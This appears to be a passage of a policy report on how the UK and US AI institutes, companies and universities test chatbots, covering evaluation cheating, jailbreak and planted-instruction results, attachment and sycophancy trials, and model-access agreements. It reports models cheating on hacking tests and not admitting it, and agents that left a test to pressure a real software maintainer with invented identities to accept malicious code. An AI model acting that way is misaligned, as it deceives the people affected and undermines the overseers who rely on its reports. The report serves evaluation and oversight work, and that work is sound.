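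AISI names models in other publications. It has published separate assessments of the hacking skills of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and in September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, names OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke the rules of its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

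The cheating matters to ordinary users mainly because the models did not reliably admit to it when AISI asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Still, a person who gives a model a task she cannot check herself may get a shortcut and an assurance that the task was done properly.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

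CAISI has been more willing to rank companies by name when one of them is Chinese. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found the DeepSeek models worse on nearly every measure. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

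In the part of the evaluation on honesty towards users, CAISI tested how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. A test built around one government's claims can't show whether American models have slants of their own. CAISI does not appear to have published a similar study of American chatbots, or any work on flattery or attachment.

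DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission. AISI has published comparable work on what Chinese models can do. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. AISI separately found that two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

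The British and American institutes have also named American companies. In late 2024 they published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. But each report covered one company's new model. The evaluation of DeepSeek was meant to show how a foreign company compared with its American competitors, and that comparison also suits a government that wants American companies to win.

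### Agents that acted against real people

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI models had gone beyond a hacking test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, each working as an agent, meaning that it took many steps by itself towards a goal. The models went beyond the test in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organisations, and it named the companies involved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

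In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse.

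The circumstances were unusual. To find out how much the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could not buy the models in the form that AISI tested.

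The numbers also do not support a firm comparison between the two companies. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so part of the Mythos total may stem from that one agent.

The disclosure was also awkward for AISI, because its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, through general monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the test. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour. Before publishing, it informed GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and warn the users they had contacted. AISI also published a technical report, said it intended to have the independent evaluator METR review the case, and in October published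 an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

Companies evidently can also publish embarrassing findings about what their models do to outsiders, at least once other people know about an incident. Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which Claude, during other hacking tests, had reached the open internet while believing it was in a simulation. It said it planned to examine the records of AISI's incident too.

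### Joint exercises and institutes elsewhere

The national institutes also test models together, through an international network. Their joint exercise in July 2025 tested agents and covered fraud, hacking and the leaking of sensitive information, according to AISI. Leaking concerns how models treat users, since the information may well be theirs. An earlier exercise checked whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages. These exercises are mainly meant to work out how to test models well, not to tell the public which company's chatbot to trust. The network continued this work at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 on good practice in evaluation.

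Singapore has come closer to studying how models treat ordinary people. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran an exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries tried to get culturally biased answers from four models, in English and in their own languages. Stereotyping users is a way of treating them badly, and a company that tests mainly in English might never notice it.

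Institutes outside Britain seem to have published little else on whether chatbots flatter people, encourage attachment or hide what they are, though some work may have appeared only in Japanese, Korean or another national language. For now, nearly all the state research on these questions comes from one team in London and the academics who work with it. AISI signed an agreement to share research findings with Australia's new AI Safety Institute in May 2026, and a joint statement with Germany in June. Both concern testing and safety in general, but they may lead to more work on these questions.

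## What companies and universities have published on the same questions

In March 2025, a month before AISI's companionship trial began, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies of ChatGPT that tested whether a more engaging chatbot makes people dependent on it. The eleven authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI, reported that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. These studies are the strongest evidence that companies do study such questions.

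### Emotional use in ChatGPT's records

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion. (The figure is 4 million in the abstract of the copy on OpenAI's website, but 3 million in its text.) To protect privacy, a language model rather than a person read each conversation and answered up to 25 set questions about it, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the chatbot had used a pet name.

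The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users showed more emotion on every measure. But most of them showed any given sign of emotion in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, while a few showed it in more than half.

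OpenAI also gave both groups a short survey and received 4,076 replies. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. The sample may be unusual because people chose whether to reply, and because the survey appeared only on the website while voice mode was at first available only on phones. But OpenAI could link each reply to that person's conversations, which no outsider could have done without its help. Among about 400 people with usable survey and conversation data, those who called ChatGPT a friend more often sought support from it and expressed affection.

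These records can't show whether the chatbot caused any of this. On the live service, most of the signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text version of ChatGPT showed more emotion towards its users. People who choose to talk to a chatbot aloud probably differ from those who type.

### The 28-day trial

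*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and received $100 if they finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text with ChatGPT's usual manner, a voice told to be professional and distant, or a voice told to be emotionally engaging. They also assigned each person to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The nine resulting groups had about 109 people each.

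The table gives the average time people spent with each version. Its other rows show how far the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, adjusted for time spent, on four- or five-point scales.

| Measure | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

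The lower rows seem to favour voice, but they are hard to interpret because they adjust for time spent, which was itself affected by the version people received. Someone who types to the text version for ten minutes a day is unusually keen, since the average there is 4.35 minutes, while ten minutes with the engaging voice is less unusual. The adjustment therefore compares keener text users with less keen voice users, which could make voice look better for people than it is.

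The engaging voice also did not produce more dependence than the neutral one. This seems to conflict with the AISI trial, where warmth increased attachment, but the two experiments varied different things. OpenAI and MIT changed the persona with written instructions, which were weaker than steering in AISI's tests. Their text version, which served as the baseline, may also have been the warmest of the three.

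The finding that attracted attention was that participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. The link was strongest for dependence. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier scores, but they didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

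Across the whole trial, loneliness fell very slightly and so did socialising, but every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether it was responsible. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. AISI's trial has a similar weakness, although it had a parallel group who talked to the chatbot only once.

Only 39 percent of the 2,539 people recruited finished the month-long study, compared with about 90 percent in AISI's trial. The smallest of the nine groups had 99 people at the end, so no version seems to have lost far more participants than the rest. But those who stayed may have liked chatbots more than those who left, and the results apply only to those who stayed.

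The most awkward detail for OpenAI concerns the tenth of participants with the heaviest use. They became significantly more dependent and socialised significantly less. The most common condition among them was the engaging voice with no set subject, which is the condition most like a commercial product.

### Anthropic's studies of Claude conversations

Anthropic has published a series of studies based on its own records. One of them, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), started with about 4.5 million conversations and used software to pick out those in which people wanted advice, counselling, company or romance. These made up 2.9 percent of the total. Companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

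The share of conversations that are emotional can give a misleading impression of how many people have them. If every user had 34 conversations a month and one was about a personal problem, 2.9 percent of conversations would be emotional, but every user would have had one. Anthropic did not analyse individual users, so its figure can't be compared with AISI's finding that a third of UK adults said they had used AI for company or support. Claude is also mainly a tool for work, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic roleplay.

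Claude resisted what users asked for or said in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations, and users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic called the absence of negative spirals reassuring. It also admitted that people tend to describe a problem first and discuss it afterwards, which could produce the same shift even if the conversation didn't help them. The study did not examine whether these conversations led to emotional dependency, a question whose answer might have embarrassed the company, and it had no data on people over time.

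A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of "disempowerment", which Anthropic describes as a reduced ability to form accurate beliefs, make one's own value judgments or act on one's own values. Examples include Claude endorsing a user's belief that others are persecuting him, or writing an entire message to a partner that the user then appears to send unchanged. The researchers found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and had risen over time.

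The researchers also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Gausen saw this danger in training on short-term preferences. She inferred it from an experiment with an altered model, while Anthropic had evidence from customers using the real product, and published it. The evidence concerns potential harm, because the researchers could read what users wrote but could not follow what happened to them afterwards.

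In 2026 Anthropic also studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance, using a million conversations from March and April. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. After adding training data on relationships, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on that subject. An automatic classifier did the scoring, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, few companies have published a sycophancy rate for real conversations, and fewer have broken it down by subject.

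### How an AI agent influenced experts

Anthropic has run experiments too, including a randomised trial on whether programmers who use AI help fail to develop their own skills. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) reports Anthropic's most striking experiment on influence. The paper starts from the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions.

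In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption by giving 50 professional data analysts an hour-long task to do with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or close an advice service for its members. This involved four technical choices, such as which measure of productivity to use, each with two defensible answers. The researchers randomly chose which answer the agent would favour and gave it hidden instructions to argue for that answer honestly, without distorting the data.

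The analysts chose the answer that the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. Without any influence the figure would have been about 50 percent, because the coin determined which answer the agent favoured. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an answer when the agent supported it than when it supported the other one. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched in 60 percent of cases.

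The coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 points, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the four earlier coin tosses alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. In a trial this small, that is a difference of about ten people. Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

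When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. People who are asked why they chose a statistical method normally give the reason and not where they heard it, so this is not necessarily self-deception. A sound argument is also a good reason to change one's mind. It would be more worrying if everyone heard the same argument. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that an agent with no instructions to take a side made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs. Thousands of analysts who worked with it could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

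The trial had one task and invented data, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that none of them knew farming and that people who did might have resisted more. Still, Anthropic published evidence that checks by qualified people may be weak, even though it sells Claude Code to professionals and customers often justify using such tools by pointing to those checks.

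### Gaps in what the companies publish

The case for this report's premise rests on questions missing from the companies' published work. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's studies report how a model's manner affects the number of customers who return or keep paying. Fang and colleagues compared an engaging voice persona with a neutral one and found that people spent 11 percent longer with the engaging one. But the trial paid all participants to return each day, so it could not show whether real customers would have returned. OpenAI could find out from its subscription records.

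OpenAI also does not appear to have repeated the 28-day trial on the models that replaced GPT-4o. A model's manner changes with each round of post-training, so results for one version may not hold for the next. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is closer to what is needed, but it covers flattery, not attachment. Companion services such as Character.AI and Nomi, which have the most to lose, do not appear to have published a comparable trial.

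Companies also decide which risks can delay a product. In December 2023 OpenAI listed persuasion among the four risks it would track under its Preparedness Framework, which governs testing before release. It removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would address the problem through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, defining it as a model's capacity to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations.

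After OpenAI's decision, its staff could still study persuasion, but a bad result no longer triggered the framework's restrictions. A reasonable argument for the change is that the framework deals with catastrophes, and it is hard to say how persuasive a model must be to cause one. Because both frameworks focus on extreme harm, neither was designed to catch a chatbot that leaves millions of people slightly too attached to it.

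### Flattery and warmth in university research

Universities have produced some of the clearest evidence on these questions. Cheng and colleagues at Stanford (2026, *Science*) tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also had participants discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

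That last experiment found both the harm and the commercial incentive, as AISI's companionship trial did for warmth. But it measured what people intended after a short exchange, and people who say they are less willing to apologise may still do so later.

In a *Nature* paper, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) at Oxford retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to respond more warmly and then tested them on questions with known answers. The warmer models made more mistakes, including on medical questions, and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Models retrained to be colder did not deteriorate in the same way, so retraining alone can't explain the errors. When AISI steered Llama, the model's sycophancy also rose with its warmth. The Oxford experiment does not rule out that a company could avoid the problem by training for warmth and accuracy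 together.

Academic researchers can also find problems with the remedies. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguished between a model giving up a correct answer because the user objects and correcting a wrong one because the user supplies evidence. They trained four small open-weight models to resist objections without evidence, then checked whether the models still accepted evidence.

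The models often became stubborn, resisting genuine corrections as well as unfounded objections. In the worst case, on a set of fact-checking questions, a Llama model gave in to unfounded objections 33 percentage points less often but accepted genuine corrections about 50 points less often. The same model improved in both respects on another set of questions, about people and other named subjects. Ma and colleagues got better results by training for both goals together, though some conflict between them remained. They tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may be better at distinguishing genuine corrections from unfounded objections. Anyone who reports only a falling sycophancy rate, as companies like to do, could miss that a model also accepts fewer genuine corrections.

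### What each kind of body does best

Companies have the best data on ordinary use and can run tests on their live products. Phang and colleagues write that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. This is a good principle, but if a company asks for consent to these experiments and not to ordinary product tests, wellbeing becomes harder to study than sales.

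Universities can choose their questions freely and compare rival companies' products, as the Stanford group did. They also have specialists in loneliness, persuasion and mental health whom an AI company would have to hire. Their main handicap is that they usually study a model from outside or retrain a smaller one. Academics see customer records only when a company lets them. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes one such project, in which groups including laboratories at Stanford and Oxford studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people were handing over consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations.

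An institute such as AISI can do most of what a university does, but on a larger scale. Its persuasion experiment had nearly 77,000 participants, while the OpenAI and MIT trial ended with 981. Large samples matter most when an effect is small or harms only a minority, as with the 23 percent of participants who fitted the dependency profile. With about 109 people in each group, a trial could easily miss a difference of 4 percentage points in the share of people affected. An institute can also repeat a trial on new models year after year, work that journals and universities reward poorly. Because it is part of the government, ministers are more likely to hear about its results.

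None of these advantages is exclusive to one kind of institution. OpenAI could afford a trial of 77,000 people, and much of AISI's best work has had university co-authors. The most informative study would combine the strengths of companies, universities and state institutes. OpenAI and MIT did part of this in a study of consenting participants who used specially created accounts.

### Unable, unwilling or silent

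Companies can study how their models affect people. OpenAI helped run a month-long randomised trial of attachment, and Anthropic measured flattery in real conversations and influence on experts. A single company can't easily test its competitors' unreleased models, but almost none of the research on attachment, flattery or persuasion has required this.

Unwillingness fits the evidence better, but only for some companies and some questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published findings that a cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing. Their reports give the most detail on how people use chatbots and the least on what a healthier persona would cost the business. This could be because commercial interest shaped the choice of questions, or because safety researchers don't think of revenue as their subject. No published document shows a manager at either company turning down a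 study of attachment for commercial reasons.

There is also some direct evidence that companies have left relevant results unpublished. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people, the company disclosed that tests on a small number of users had looked favourable. It therefore had results on how people responded to a sycophantic model before the public knew there was a problem. Such tests measure whether users like a version, so they don't show that OpenAI measured harm and hid it. The FTC's orders cover these tests, so the companies' unpublished answers to the commission are the most likely place to learn whether any company has compared a warm persona with a cool one without publishing the result.

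## Access to models and independence from companies and governments

AISI and CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model or an unpublished test result. What they can study and publish about model behaviour therefore depends on how much each company chooses to show them and on what their own governments allow.

### Levels of access

Anyone with an account can test how a model currently replies to a given message. AISI's studies of flattery and of whether chatbots admit to being AI needed little more access than that. But researchers usually reach a model through its API, an interface that lets a program send text and receive replies, and this leaves out parts of the product. The ChatGPT app adds OpenAI's system prompt and often a memory of earlier chats, both of which shape the model's persona. A test through the API may therefore measure a somewhat different persona from the one most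 people talk to.

Testers with early access to a model can find out whether it flatters people more than the model it will replace, while the company can still change it. In 2025 AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, meaning conduct its developer did not intend. A flattery test of a few hundred messages takes hours and would fit easily into the weeks before a launch, but the company would have to postpone the launch to fit in a month-long trial of attachment. A company could also supply several snapshots from different points in post-training, so that testers could find out when the flattery appeared.

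Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models without the usual safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These versions attempt tasks that the commercial product refuses, so testers can measure how well a model would deceive or manipulate a victim for a criminal who had broken its safeguards. They add little to the study of users' attachment to chatbots, because safeguards don't normally stop a chatbot from being friendly.

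Researchers need a model's weights, the internal parameters that training produces, to vary its manner precisely. The companionship trial required access to weights, so Kirk and colleagues could steer Llama, an open-weight model, but not the personas of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their comparison of commercial models' warmth with Llama's assumes that people would respond to a commercial model much as they did to a version of Llama with the same warmth score. The trial could not test this assumption.

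With the weights of GPT-4o, the researchers could have given half the participants the persona that OpenAI was selling and the other half a less warm version of the same model. OpenAI could also have kept the weights, run the model on its own servers and let the researchers supply the steering vector that reduces warmth. Some companies sell retraining as a service without revealing the weights, but each round produces only one new model, whereas researchers can adjust the strength of a vector to test many levels of warmth.

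Usage logs can show how many customers talk to a chatbot for hours in ordinary life, and a live product test can show whether a change of persona makes them return more often. Regulators have demanded records of this kind, but no published agreement commits a company to sharing them with a state institute. AISI could get some logs without a company's help, because several large services let users download their own conversations, which volunteers could donate. However, the volunteers might not be typical users, and only the company can randomly assign personas to its customers.

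### What the agreements cover

The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which usually has no legal force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the two older partnerships continued under "updated MOUs".

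The 2026 agreements are explicitly about national security. They allow testing in classified settings, and staff from across the government may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

AISI's partnerships are broader. The table shows what the parties have announced.

| Agreement | Date | Main subjects | Emotional or social effects |
|---|---|---|---|
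| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | Not mentioned |
| UK with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Security and safety research, economic effects | Named by Google DeepMind |
| AISI with ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voices | February 2026 | Security of voice AI | "Societal implications" of voice AI |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | National security testing | Not mentioned |
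| AISI with Microsoft | May 2026 | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Chatbots and users in "sensitive contexts" |

AISI also works with OpenAI and Anthropic on the security of their models, which it describes as voluntary collaboration.

The partnership with Google DeepMind comes closest to the subject of the companionship trial. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Google DeepMind's Isaac and Larter (2025) list three areas of joint research, including "socioaffective misalignment", which they define as a model following its instructions correctly but behaving in ways that do not serve human wellbeing. An example would be a chatbot that does everything its user asks but leaves her lonelier.

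The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, published the same day, lists only the other two areas: monitoring models' reasoning and studying AI's effects on the economy. AISI called these the "initial" areas, so it may have planned to begin the social research later. Still, it's odd that the government institute left out a commercially delicate topic that the company advertised.

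Even if the work goes ahead, it may not test the persona that Gemini's customers use. Isaac and Larter describe an investigation of "ethical implications". When Fortune (2025) asked whether the partnership might affect AISI's objectivity, Isaac said the partnership dealt with future questions rather than present models.

The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the social research in a single sentence. The phrase "sensitive contexts" could mean a user in a mental health crisis, a teenager asking about sex, or a patient asking about a diagnosis. Neither the institute nor Microsoft has announced a study of how Microsoft's own chatbot affects its users.

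The American agreements of 2024 might also leave a gap, because they covered access to "major new models" and a company can change a model's persona without releasing a new one. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was an update to an existing product, so an institute that tested only new models would have missed it.

### Publication, company review and withdrawal

The fullest public text of an access agreement is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which is voluntary, runs for 36 months and includes no financial commitments. Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access" to its leading models, but the memorandum does not specify whether this means an early version, a version without safeguards or deeper access. The two sides may not process personal data together unless they sign a separate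 agreement, so the memorandum by itself gives AISI no access to identifiable users' conversations.

The memorandum does not say who may publish results, whether the company sees a draft first, or how either side can leave. Because it is not binding, Google DeepMind could presumably stop cooperating at any time. Both parties promised joint publications from their research partnership, and Isaac told Fortune that the researchers would publish their results for anyone to review. But a promise to publish joint work does not settle what happens if AISI alone finds something the company dislikes.

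Less is public about the American agreements. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that nobody outside the parties had the full text of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the announcement gave no consequences for a company that ignored the results. CAISI has since removed documents about its testing agreements, according to press reports cited in a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman.

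A company may have legitimate reasons to review a draft report, such as checking that it does not reveal a trade secret or an unrepaired security hole, or correcting factual errors. But a veto gives a company much more power over a report than 14 days to correct mistakes, and readers of an institute's report can't tell which, if either, the company had. The institutes could tell them by printing the terms of review in each report.

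### What the law can compel

Britain has no law requiring companies to submit models for testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach.

American federal testing is also voluntary, so a company can legally decline it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration finished a new set of tests for leading models in August 2026. The tests measure hacking ability, so they would not show a company whether its chatbot flatters people.

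The European Union has gone much further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. If a developer's documents aren't enough to show whether it has complied, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The timetable adopted in 2024 gave the Commission these powers from August 2026.

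The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers should assess, and describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. AISI's persuasion experiments fit that description well, but a chatbot that makes many people slightly too fond of it does not, because this can happen without anyone intending to distort anything. The Commission might still argue that widespread dependence is a risk to public health, but it would have to show that the risk comes from the most powerful models in particular. AISI's evidence on attachment came from a Llama model that was far from the most powerful.

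American states mostly require AI developers to provide documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws focus on catastrophes, which California defines as causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. Neither law gives state officials a right to test a model before release.

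California's separate law on companion chatbots is more relevant. From July 2027, it requires operators to report annually how often they refer users to crisis services. These figures will provide some information about users in acute danger, but none about the far larger number who might be spending more time with a chatbot than is good for them.

### Dependence on the companies

An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even if none of them threatens to withhold models. If AISI published a trial showing that a company's AI persona harmed people, the company could take a little longer to send its next model, and AISI's staff could foresee this when they chose what to study. AISI sometimes leaves companies' names out of its results, which is one way to avoid conflict with them, although there can be better reasons for doing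 so.

AISI's record in 2026 is evidence against a simple version of this worry, because it named OpenAI and Anthropic in several unfavourable reports. However, those reports were about hacking and cheating, and the companies had already admitted to similar incidents. AISI has not published a trial showing that a named company's current persona makes customers attached or unhappy, so we do not know how a company would react to one.

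Staff also move between the institutes and the companies. The AI Security Institute tells recruits that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They bring knowledge about how companies train models, which AISI could hardly get otherwise. Some will presumably want to go back, and the companies can pay far more. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a pay package of €190 million, which is more than the annual budget of CAISI, the European AI Office or AISI (LawAI, 2026).

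Companies and AISI also share ideas and authors. An Anthropic employee helped write AISI's study of chatbots and voters. Kirk, the companionship trial's first author, wrote the paper on socioaffective alignment with Gabriel of Google DeepMind, which now uses similar language to describe its joint research with AISI. The collaboration may have helped the subject get attention inside a large AI company, but it also means a company with a product to sell is helping define the problem. For example, a definition focused on individual users' long-term preferences might lead to different tests from one focused on time spent or money paid.

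The AI Security Institute (AISI) is publicly funded, receiving £66 million a year according to a 2024 AISI page. As far as the public record shows, companies fund only particular programmes. One is AISI's Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems work as intended. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Computer Weekly reports that other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind involves no payment.

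The Alignment Project funds outside researchers and does not cover attachment. A grant-holder who depends on the fund may still hesitate to embarrass one of its donors. A university department that took OpenAI's money would have the same potential conflict of interest, and most journals would expect it to declare the funding.

### AISI's place in government

The department that housed AISI until July 2026 was also responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain. In February 2025, it announced the institute's new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic to pursue the opportunities of AI.

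The first section of the memorandum with Google DeepMind covers the use of AI in public services, including a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The third section covers AISI's access to models. If AISI found that Gemini's manner made teenagers dependent on it, the finding would embarrass ministers who were discussing a version for schools. The memorandum provides some protection by stating that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in them.

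Moving AISI to the Cabinet Office separated it from the department that negotiated this agreement, but it still answers to ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a planned government bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, giving it more distance from ministers.

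AISI's research on influence continued after the institute changed its name. The greater danger is that a future government would decide not to fund such a trial, rather than that a minister would order researchers to alter a number. The government could drop the work from a research plan without anyone having to suppress a result.

No documented case has emerged of a minister or company making AISI delay, soften or drop a finding about model behaviour. The possible signs of interference in its record have ordinary explanations. AISI released its survey of voters more than a year after the election it covered, but that delay is normal for academic work, especially for a paper that also included later experiments. The short summary of its trends report described withdrawal symptoms more mildly than the full report did, but AISI left the stronger wording public.

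The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because a study that AISI dropped early would leave little trace. The companionship trial had two safeguards that other projects could copy. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so outsiders could have noticed if no results appeared, and several of them worked at Oxford and did not answer to a minister. Britain's official statisticians go further by announcing release dates in advance, which makes it hard for ministers to delay a bad unemployment figure until after an election.

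### Access from abroad

AISI also depends on the US government, because most of the models it wants to test are American. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the dispute concerned a perceived flaw that adversaries might exploit, and Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying with the order.

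AISI was running Mythos 5 in its hacking tests by late July, so any interruption to its own access was brief. But the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee warned that same month that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access. A British law requiring companies to submit models would be of limited use if an American order forbade them to comply.

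Restrictions on access are less likely to affect research on personas than research on hacking. A government is unlikely to classify information about a chatbot's friendliness as a strategic secret, and anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

### Withheld reports in Washington

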